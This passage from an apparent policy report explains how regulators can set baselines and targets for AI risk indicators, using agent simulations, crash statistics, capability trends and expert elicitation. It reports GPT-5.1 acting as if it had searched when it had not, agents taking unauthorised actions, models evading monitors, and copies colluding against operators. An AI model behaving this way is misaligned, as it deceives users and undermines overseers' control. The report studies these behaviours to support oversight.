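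The hindsight analysis found a problem that OpenAI's tests did not track. GPT-5.1 had sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers concluded that an automated audit of the simulated conversations would have revealed this before release.

One part of the study comes especially close to rebuilding a historical series. The team ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the same 100,000 public conversations, which other researchers had collected in 2023 and 2024. The results correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in real use 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimated rates were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when the team used OpenAI's recent conversations. An error of 2.4 could hide a halving of the true rate or create the appearance of one. A series rebuilt this way can show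 large differences between models, but it is too rough to judge whether a target of a 50% reduction has been met.

Some errors were much larger. For example, the team predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated software and the real product, which OpenAI says it can partly fix.

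Overall, the simulations were no more accurate for GPT-5.4 than a much simpler method, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulations did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So a developer that already monitors its current model has a reasonable first estimate for the next one, and simulation is most valuable when behaviour may have changed. Misbehaviour rates also varied a good deal from week to week during a single model's release, so either kind of baseline should cover more than a week or two.

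Withdrawn models limit how far back comparisons can go, because once a company stops offering a model, outside researchers cannot rerun it unless they have the underlying files. A regulator that expects to need such comparisons should require developers to preserve old models and give evaluators access to them.

Newer tools are a problem even when the old model still exists. An agent from 2025 may never have worked with the software that a 2027 test includes. If evaluators add that software, they measure a combination that nobody used in 2025. If they leave it out, the old and new models take different tests. It is probably fairest to report results with and without the software for at least one model, so that readers can see how much the tools matter.

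Williams and colleagues also tried to recreate the software around coding agents, using roughly 120,000 records of work by OpenAI's staff and another AI model to simulate the tools. At first, a detector mistook the simulated record for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original code, past tool responses and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected by chance. Realistic reruns of agents are therefore possible, but they require data that usually only the developer has.

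### Borrowing a comparison from human performance

When a machine takes over work that people already do, their record can serve as the baseline. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas over the same period, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault (Waymo, 2026).

The latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Waymo calculated that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Waymo reports 55 fewer, or 95%, which implies about 3 instead of 58. Three crashes would be far too few to establish a trend in Waymo's own record, but they are strong evidence of a lower rate when compared with the 58 expected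 from human drivers.

The comparison is more reliable when the two groups match closely. City driving differs from motorway driving, so Waymo compares the two groups in the same places. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts still consider the data limited because the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results therefore can't support a claim about driving in general.

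An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough for a police report than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, which a regulator looking only at the combined figure would have missed.

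The IIHS could draw on data from about 222 billion miles of human driving. There is no equivalent human record for unauthorised actions by AI agents, because employers rarely count how often programmers exceed their permissions. A regulator could commission one by giving human contractors and AI agents the same tasks and access. Both groups would also need the same monitoring, since logs can capture everything an agent does but much of what people do goes unrecorded.

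Even a fair comparison would not make the human rate an acceptable target. If a programmer and an agent each overstep once in 1,000 tasks, the programmer might overstep once a year, while agents that complete 10 million tasks would overstep 10,000 times. Copies of one model may also all share the same fault. Some risks, such as many copies of a model acting together against their operators, have no human equivalent that could provide a rate.

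### Why incident counts rise when reporting improves

Comparisons also go wrong when one side reports more of its incidents. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* examined 736 crashes on public roads in which automated driving was switched on. It estimated that only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would have had to report them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police statistics would have overstated the automated cars' crashes more than fourfold. The researchers instead applied a common standard. For example, they treated any crash in which an airbag opened as reportable because of the speed involved and the cost of replacing the airbag.

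Lists of AI agent incidents are at an earlier stage. Most of the public cases on METR's list come from Anthropic's own reports. If three other developers published in the same detail, the list could grow several times over without any agent behaving worse. AISI's audit of its past evaluations may also add cases to periods that now show few incidents. A regulator that used today's list as a baseline would then mistake better reporting for rising danger.

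Voluntary reporting has a much longer history in medicine than in AI. Regulatory guidance advises drug companies not to calculate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports by doctors and patients. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* describes testing how much missing reports might matter by repeating the calculation with up to 10 times as many cases. Nobody yet knows whether a factor of 10 would be too high or too low for AI agents.

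ICAO advises against targets for the number of safety reports, because a maximum discourages reporting and a minimum encourages trivial reports. A regulator could instead set its baseline using incidents that are hard to miss, such as those that force a developer to shut down an agent, and publish the count alongside the share of runs with adequate logs. It could also plant known test events in the logs, measure what fraction the developer's monitoring catches, and use that fraction to correct the reported rate. The correction works only if real incidents are as easy to find as the planted events.

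### Measuring only the change that AI adds

For some risks, the relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm. Researchers can measure it without historical data by giving a difficult task to two similar groups and letting only one use the AI model. The other group's performance is the starting value.

The result depends heavily on which tools the comparison group can use. Suppose 10% of people can complete the task with tools from 2023, 18% with the best AI model already available, and 20% with a new model. The new model doubles the success rate compared with the 2023 tools, but adds two percentage points compared with the best available model.

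AI developers disagree about which comparison to use. When the Frontier Model Forum reviewed their policies in June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, before counting any safeguards. Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta asked whether a model made "net new" outcomes possible, and Amazon looked for a "material" increase over other public tools. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if a competitor had released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to disclose the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

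The argument for a marginal comparison is that withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. A fixed standard may penalise a careful company while its competitors carry on, and it does not adjust for changes in the threat unrelated to AI. But marginal comparisons allow the risk creep that the Forum warns about. Suppose a regulator lets each new model raise the yearly chance of a disaster by up to 10% of its current level. After ten such models the chance could be 2.6 times as high, and after twenty 6.7 times, even if every developer followed the rule. A single reckless release would also raise the baseline for everyone else.

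A regulator could limit the build-up of risk across releases by judging each model on the risk it adds and also capping the total increase since a fixed date. When the total approached the cap, even a small addition would need stronger safeguards. Someone would have to track the whole market, because no single developer can see the combined effect of all the others' models.

Uplift is also a change in ability, while a risk tolerance applies to the chance of harm. Doubling a 1-in-100 annual chance of an attack adds a hundred times as much risk as doubling a 1-in-10,000 chance. To apply a limit, the regulator still has to know roughly how likely an attack was without AI, and for the rarest attacks that figure usually comes from expert judgement.

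## Setting targets from trend scenarios

A regulator that knows an indicator's starting value still doesn't know how high the indicator would go without further action, or how low a serious effort could bring it. Trend scenarios estimate both by projecting the indicator under stated assumptions about what drives it and what people do about it. The regulator then sets the target between the level expected without further action and the level full effort could achieve. Conservation scientists have also used this approach, including for England's species targets.

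### From drivers to a target

The first step is to choose the drivers, the factors that raise or lower the indicator. For unauthorised actions by AI agents, three would be enough to start: the share of runs in which an agent has broad access to outside systems, the chance that it then attempts an unauthorised action, and the share of attempts that a monitor blocks. If agents have broad access in 40% of runs, make an attempt in 2% of those, and have no monitor, they complete 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 unauthorised actions per run, or 8 per 1,000 runs.

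The regulator then writes one scenario without new action and at least two with it. In the scenario without new action, developers still release new models, customers give agents more access, and existing rules stay in force. Each scenario needs a range, because nobody knows how the models of 2028 will behave. The figures in the table are hypothetical.

| Case | Runs with broad access | Attempts in those runs | Attempts blocked | Unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs |
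|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, early 2027 | 40% | 2% | None | 8 |
| No new action, end of 2028 | 80% | 1–3% | None | 8–24 |
| Access held at 40%, end of 2028 | 40% | 1–3% | None | 4–12 |
| Access held at 40% and a monitor added, end of 2028 | 40% | 1–3% | 75% | 1–3 |

A limit of 4 per 1,000 is below every value in the no-action case, so developers could not expect to meet it by waiting. Holding access steady would be enough only if the new models' behavior fell at the best end of the range. Adding the monitor would meet the limit with a little room for error. Developers might meet a limit of 10 without doing anything, but almost nothing they could do would get them to a limit of 1.

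This reasoning depends on accurate ranges, so the 75% for the monitor should come from trials. The drivers may also change together. A more capable model might attempt more unauthorised actions and evade the monitor more often. If the monitor blocked only 25% of attempts by the worst-behaved models, the top of the last range would rise from 3 to 9, and even full effort might not meet the target. The regulator should therefore test bad combinations of assumptions as well as changing them one at a time.

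### Judging the pace against what others have achieved

The full-effort case can easily become wishful thinking. One check is to compare the pace it requires with what others have managed from a similar starting point. The World Bank's *How should countries set realistic and ambitious development targets?* describes how to do this for national statistics by modeling the typical path of an indicator across countries and calculating how long countries have usually taken to move from one level to another. In its example, Nepal can base a 2050 target for deaths among children under five on the typical pace across countries, its own past pace, or the pace of a benchmark such as the best performer in its region.

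The method shows why some of the United Nations' development goals for 2030 were unattainable from the start. At a normal pace of progress, many countries would need more than a hundred years to reach goals like ending poverty or supplying clean water to everyone. The World Bank still sees value in ambitious targets, and credits India's national target for ending open defecation with mobilising money and a huge public campaign. But this is a single success, chosen after the event, so it doesn't show how often an ambitious target has this effect.

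For AI, the comparison would be between developers. If several had already cut their rate of unauthorised actions from 8 to 4 per 1,000, and had typically taken a year, a target of 4 within a year would be realistic for another developer starting at 8. If the fastest had taken five months, a five-month target would be ambitious but possible. Nobody has published such records. The World Bank also warns that past trends may not predict future progress well when technology is changing. A developer that halved the rate for one model may find it harder to do the same for the next. The approach is better suited to safeguard indicators, such as the time staff take to contain an agent, because that work changes less from one model to the next.

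### Extrapolating a short series

Most of these scenarios assume how capable models will become, and METR's time horizon provides a data series that can be extended to estimate this. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of its tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

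Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D

which is a straight line with slope 1/D. An analyst plots each leading model's horizon on a log scale against its release date, fits a line, and inverts the slope to get the doubling time. METR found that this fits its data much better than steady growth by a fixed amount. It rejected curves that level off, because the data show no slowdown yet and tiny changes in the early points would produce wildly different ceilings.

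The estimated trend depends on when the data start. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The shorter periods capture a recent change of pace better, but they contain fewer models. If models appear at a steady rate, halving the length of the record makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large, because there are half as many points and they span half the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had too little data when it looked for a recent acceleration on one of four measures. It found that the other three had sped up. It found no change on this one, but it had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, which was too little for a firm conclusion.

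Small errors in the slope grow as the forecast extends further ahead. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time of models since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, those doubling times give 59 to 88 hours after six months, 130 to 287 hours after one year, and about 630 to 3,100 hours after two. The top of the range is 1.5 times the bottom after six months and nearly five times after two years, even though the calculation assumes that the trend never changes.

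### A worked example

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a regulator wants stronger safeguards in place before any model reaches a horizon of 160 hours (four 40-hour working weeks).

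The horizon has to grow by a factor of 160/27, or about 5.9, which is about 2.57 doublings (log₂(160/27)). This would take about 9 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and about 18 months if it doubles every 7 months, an illustrative figure close to METR's original long-run estimate.

| Doubling time | Time from 27 to 160 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's fit since 2024) | 7.5 months | July 2027 |
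| 3.6 months (METR's November 2026 estimate) | 9 months | August 2027 |
| 131 days (METR's fit since 2023) | 11 months | October 2027 |
| 7 months (illustrative) | 18 months | May 2028 |

The starting value is uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift every point on the log scale by the same amount, so it would not change the slope, but it would change the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if it applied to the 27 hours, it would move the arrival of 160 hours by more than four months at the faster pace and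 more than eight at the slower one.

Forecasters have already misjudged which pace to assume. When the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The essay reports a forecast of 24 hours, based on a suspicion that progress had sped up, but even that soon looked too low. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024. It expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) accounted for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so METR's figures showed no slowdown by November.

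### What this means for review dates

If safeguards take six months to build and test, work has to begin by late February 2027 on the 3.6-month trend, but could wait until November 2027 on the 7-month one. A regulator who set the threshold in November 2026 and reviewed it a year later would find, on the faster trend, that a model had crossed it three months earlier. An annual review may be enough for the safety target, but the forecast behind it needs checking every quarter, because horizons would grow by almost 80% in that time at the faster pace.

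The International AI Safety Report, which assesses the evidence for some 30 governments, had to change its schedule for this reason. Its first edition came out in January 2025. In October, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) announced the first of its interim updates.

A regulator can also start preparations when the indicator reaches a set level instead of on a set date. With a six-month lead time and a 3.6-month doubling time, that trigger level is 160 × 2^(−6/3.6), or about 50 hours. If the doubling time turned out to be 7 months, the same trigger would leave almost a year to prepare. Measurement error weakens this safety margin. If the 27-hour figure were too low by a factor of 2.3, the true horizon would be 62 hours, already past the trigger, which is an argument for starting work on the safeguards immediately.

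Someone also has to take the measurements on time. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and it doesn't promise to test every notable model. A regulator that relied on a level trigger would have to require a test before each major release.

### When the trend breaks

All these dates assume that the line stays straight. Pretraining loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models in November 2026 show how badly that assumption can fail. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (in this case OpenAI's own code) before developers train it for particular uses, and lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

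OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics came with a model that had a loss of about 0.76, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Moving from 0.76 into that range would take about three to four years on the old slope, but five or six months on the new one. A planner in 2025 who fitted a line to three years of steady data would have forecast a narrow range that proved wrong.

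People disagree about what caused the break, and the cause affects the forecast. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If so, the steep slope is partly a catch-up and should flatten. OpenAI, however, thinks that AI's own contributions could bring a rapid series of further advances as soon as 2027. Some of the change might also be a measurement artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the figures may mishandle a change in how models split text into units, and says that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the measurement itself,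 though Mowshowitz doubts this. Thirteen data points are too few to decide between these explanations, so a regulator should keep a fast and a slow scenario and prepare safeguards for the fast one.

The flat part of the curve was also misleading. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model could do far more. Most of the gains came from training after pretraining, which this indicator doesn't capture. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues found that the advances of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs, so a scenario based only on the size of training runs would have missed them.

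Test scores show other breaks. People can solve every environment in the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that leading models scored under 1% when it launched the test in March. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

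AISI saw an equally sudden change on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but AISI reported in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both newer models succeeded in every completed run. The earlier pass rate of zero gave little warning of this change. The result doesn't show how often the models would break into a defended company, because the test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

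### Floors and ceilings

Gradual improvement at individual steps can produce jumps like these in the headline score. For example, a break-in might take 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36% of attempts, and at 99% in 82%.

When a task is scored only on completion, a model that fails at step 2 and one that fails at step 19 both score zero, so the early results show no trend to extend. Statisticians call this a floor effect. The remedy is to record a measure that improves before models can complete the whole task, such as the number of steps completed or success on easier versions. METR's time horizon does this by including tasks of very different lengths.

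A ceiling effect hides differences between models that pass nearly everything. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, leading models went from about 75% to 85% between December 2024 and October 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. That ten-point gain means wrong answers fell by about two-fifths. As scores approach the maximum, progress plotted on an ordinary scale will appear to slow down even if it hasn't.

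METR has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged set take a person eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just 5 of those. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few remain that could show its limit. Since May 2026, METR has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on this set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one model whose estimated horizon had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

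Using harder tasks solves this but changes the estimates in the series. METR's January revision cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although both calculations used mostly the same models. The 27-hour figure comes from an even newer set of tasks, so comparing it with earlier estimates could confuse growth in ability with a change of test. Rerunning older models on the new tasks helps to separate the two, and METR did this in January for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

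Pretraining loss raises a different difficulty because nobody knows how low it can go. It can't reach zero, since some of any text is unpredictable. OpenAI expects improvements in loss to shrink as models approach the limit, but it also expects each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability. A regulator who took the flattening curve as a sign of safety would therefore relax oversight while models were still becoming much more capable.

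### Tests and real work

A model that reaches a threshold of 160 hours on METR's tasks also can't necessarily replace an employee for a month. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares agents with people who are new to the work. Agents do much worse on messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

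Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data should replace benchmark trends. He estimates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while projections on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those projections implied.

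The gap in levels is a good reason not to read benchmark hours as real working hours. The evidence on growth is weaker, since it covers only four months at one company, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, at different levels. For dangerous abilities, the choice between the two series also depends on the threat. Attackers can often choose a well-defined goal and check whether they have reached it, so the benchmark's tidier tasks may resemble their work more than office research does. A regulator could track both series and use the faster one to schedule safeguards.

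### Why a forecast cannot set the limit

A trend in capabilities can show when safeguards must be ready, but not what level of risk is acceptable. METR's data alone can't justify a threshold of 160 hours. That requires an argument about what a model with that time horizon could do, how much harm could follow and how well the safeguards would prevent it. If models approach 160 hours sooner than expected, the regulator should bring the safeguards forward. If it instead raised the threshold to 300 hours because models were about to reach 160, the threshold would no longer limit what developers were already going to do.

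The same mistake is easy to make with scenario-based targets. In the hypothetical agent example, the middle of the no-action range is 16 unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs. A target of 12 would be a 25% improvement on that projection, but it would let the rate rise by half from its starting value of 8. It might be the best that developers can do with limited effort, but it is still too high if the risk tolerance corresponds to a rate of 4. The regulator would then have to demand more safeguards or restrict where people use the agents.

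OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on levels of pretraining loss that none of them will go below until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a concrete milestone. The trend in loss determines how long they have to reach that milestone, but what counts as good enough monitoring is a separate decision. OpenAI has not yet proposed a figure for the limit or specified the milestone in detail.

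Anthropic has drawn a comparable line: it plans to have better security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. METR's best guess was that progress in October 2026 was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic could therefore be on either side of its line. Outsiders can't narrow the range much, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Waiting for proof that a model has crossed the line would mean preparing too late, so the safeguards should be ready when the upper end of the range reaches it.

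## Setting targets from expert judgement

A regulator can ask experts when it needs a starting value that nobody has measured yet, or a probability for an event that has never happened. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates, with their uncertainty, from people with relevant knowledge. Much of it comes from nuclear safety. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) traces the first attempt at a standard procedure to a 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The experts' answers in that study differed so much that it was unclear how to check or combine them.

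Colson and Cooke consider expert elicitation unnecessary where good records exist and inappropriate where a field has no related measurements. They add that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave, which is true of much AI misuse. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) cites evidence that experts are more useful for judging current levels than for predicting change. A panel is therefore a better source for today's rate of unauthorised actions by AI agents than for the rate in 2028.

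### From a question to a set of estimates

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate the rate of unauthorised actions by AI agents before developers have published any logs. It could ask a panel of experts: "If auditors examine 50,000 randomly chosen customer runs from the first quarter of 2027, how many unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs will they find under the published definition?" If the regulator asked only "How often do agents misbehave?", each expert would answer a different question. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend describing a measurement that is possible in principle, even if nobody can carry it out in practice. Auditors could carry out this one, so the regulator could later check the panel's answers.

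Questions can remain ambiguous even after careful drafting. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish. The agencies that collect the data had reviewed the wording, but two questions were still ambiguous. One participant changed an estimate from 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6 once discussion began. Another question, on stranded turtles, could not be scored because the reporting method changed during the study.

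Next, the regulator chooses the panel. Rowe and Wright suggest 5 to 20 people from different specialities, which here might include engineers who run agents, security staff who investigate incidents, and auditors. Credentials are a poor guide to accuracy, since Hemming and colleagues found no important correlation between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated expertise. Their participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, but the women's estimates were better calibrated. When participants gave ranges they were 80% confident in, the men's ranges contained the true value 61% of the time and the women's, which were somewhat wider, 81%. Groups of five to nine people did as well as all 58 people who finished the study combined. About a quarter of the participants dropped out between rounds, so Hemming and colleagues advise recruiting 10 to 12.

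The regulator should also record and publish each member's employer, funding, shareholdings and public positions on AI policy, so that readers can check whether the estimates vary with these affiliations and views. Excluding everyone with an interest would remove most of the people who have seen agents' logs.

Each expert then gives four numbers in private: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the true value lies in the range. To compare ranges, the analyst rescales them to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert answers 2, 14 and 6 unauthorised actions per 1,000 runs, with 60% confidence. To convert this to an 80% range, the analyst multiplies each distance from the best estimate by 80/60:

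lower limit = 6 − (6 − 2) × 80/60 ≈ 0.7

upper limit = 6 + (14 − 6) × 80/60 ≈ 16.7

The expert sees the new range and can change it. Hemming and colleagues cite research showing that people are less overconfident when they have to choose the confidence level themselves, which is a reason to ask for it even though it is adjusted afterwards.

A facilitator shows the panel all the estimates, without names, and the reasons for them. In a 1996 experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who saw others' reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who saw only averages, but their changes were more likely to improve accuracy. After the discussion, each panel member submits a second estimate in private, and the analyst combines these using a rule chosen in advance.

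The published report should include every anonymous estimate as well as the combined figure. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that the report should explain who counted as an expert, how many people dropped out, when the rounds were due to stop and how the organisers judged consensus.

### Three protocols for the same question

The best-known protocols differ mainly in how much the experts interact and whether their answers count equally. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi and the source of the four-number question above. Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts first. The figures in the last row of the table are hypothetical.

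| | Delphi | IDEA | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each expert provides | Usually one estimate | Low, high and best estimates, with a confidence level | Values they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below |
| Contact between experts | Anonymous written feedback, usually over two or three rounds | Facilitated discussion between two private estimates | Optional, and each expert answers alone |
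| How the analyst combines answers | Mean or median, with equal weights | Usually an average with equal weights | Average of the experts' distributions, weighted by test scores |
| Possible result for the agent question | 8 per 1,000 | 8 per 1,000, with an 80% range of 3 to 20 | 5% chance of a rate below 2, 50% below 8, 95% below 30 |

Delphi is the simplest method, but a single estimate doesn't show how unsure each expert is. IDEA needs more work from the panel, although Hemming and colleagues ran an IDEA panel in five weeks with a conference call, emails and PDF forms. The classical model requires the most preparation because someone has to find good test questions.

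### How test scores become weights

In the classical model, experts first answer questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For questions about AI agents, a developer might supply unpublished counts of actions that its monitor blocked last month. General-knowledge questions don't work, because experts do no better on them than anyone else and the results don't predict performance in their own field.

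The three values that an expert gives for each question create four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄ and the actual shares s₁ to s₄. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for the mismatch over N test questions:

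T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)

T is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score C is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard choice for judging such mismatches.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For expert A, one true answer falls below the lowest value, four fall in the first middle interval, five in the second and none above the highest value. T is then about 1.5 and C about 0.68. Expert B gives narrow ranges, so three true answers fall below the lowest value, two in each middle interval and three above the highest value. T is then about 15 and C only 0.002.

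An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also rewards precision. For each question, the analyst takes a background range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, plus a 10% margin at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of that background range that interval k occupies, the information score I is the average over all questions of

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

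This is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a small part of the range. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

w ∝ C × I if C is at least α, and w = 0 otherwise

The analyst chooses the cutoff α that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. Even without a cutoff, A would get about 99% of the weight if B's information score were three times A's. Such uneven weights are typical because calibration scores differ between experts by orders of magnitude, while information scores differ only by a factor of about three.

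The calibration formula assumes that the test questions are independent. If ten questions all concern the capabilities of new AI models and progress suddenly speeds up, a good expert may miss all ten in the same direction. In Calleo's simulations, with this kind of dependence, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones. A test for AI experts should therefore mix subjects, such as incident counts, repair times and the results of safeguard trials.

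### How well the protocols have performed

Delphi has the longest record. For *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 factual questions from students in 14 groups. Anonymous feedback usually made the groups' estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate. In Rowe and Wright's later review, Delphi outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five studies, did worse in one and tied in one. It outperformed simple averages of estimates from people who had no contact with each other in 12 studies, did worse in two and tied in two.

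It is less clear why Delphi works. In some experiments, people who answered again without any feedback did as well as Delphi groups or better. Rowe and Wright think this may be because most researchers gave only averages as feedback and used students instead of experts.

In Hemming and colleagues' study of the IDEA protocol, the typical group's 80% ranges contained the true value 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second, a gain of about one question out of the 13 scored. When individuals changed a best estimate, they typically improved it 67% of the time, but when the groups' averages changed, they improved only 52% of the time. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may come from looking at the questions a second time.

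The classical model has been validated on far more data. Cooke and colleagues compiled 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts were calibrated poorly enough to fail a standard test at the 5% level. To see whether test scores predict performance on other questions, the researchers calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and applied them to the rest. The weighted panel got a better combined score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies. They also shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts differed only by luck.

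This is good evidence that some experts judge uncertainty better than others, but the benefit of weighting experts by performance depends on the measure. Performance weights do better than equal weights on the combined score, which is the model's own measure, because they give narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on new questions was slightly lower than that of equal weights (0.43 against 0.54). For single best estimates, the reported figures imply that errors were only about 13% larger with equal weights than with performance weights.

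Performance weighting can also give all the weight to a single expert, as the standard version of the model did in 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed. A regulator might find it hard to defend a national safety target that rests on one anonymous person's answers, however well that person scored on the test questions. For the agent question, IDEA with equal weights is a sensible default. If ten good test questions are available, the regulator can publish the performance-weighted result alongside the equal-weighted one.

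### Combining five estimates

Even with equal weights, the analyst has to choose how to average the experts' answers. Suppose the regulator also asks for the probability that AI agents will cause an incident that does more than £10 million of damage in the coming year, and its limit for that probability is 1%. Five experts answer 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Within the 1% limit? |
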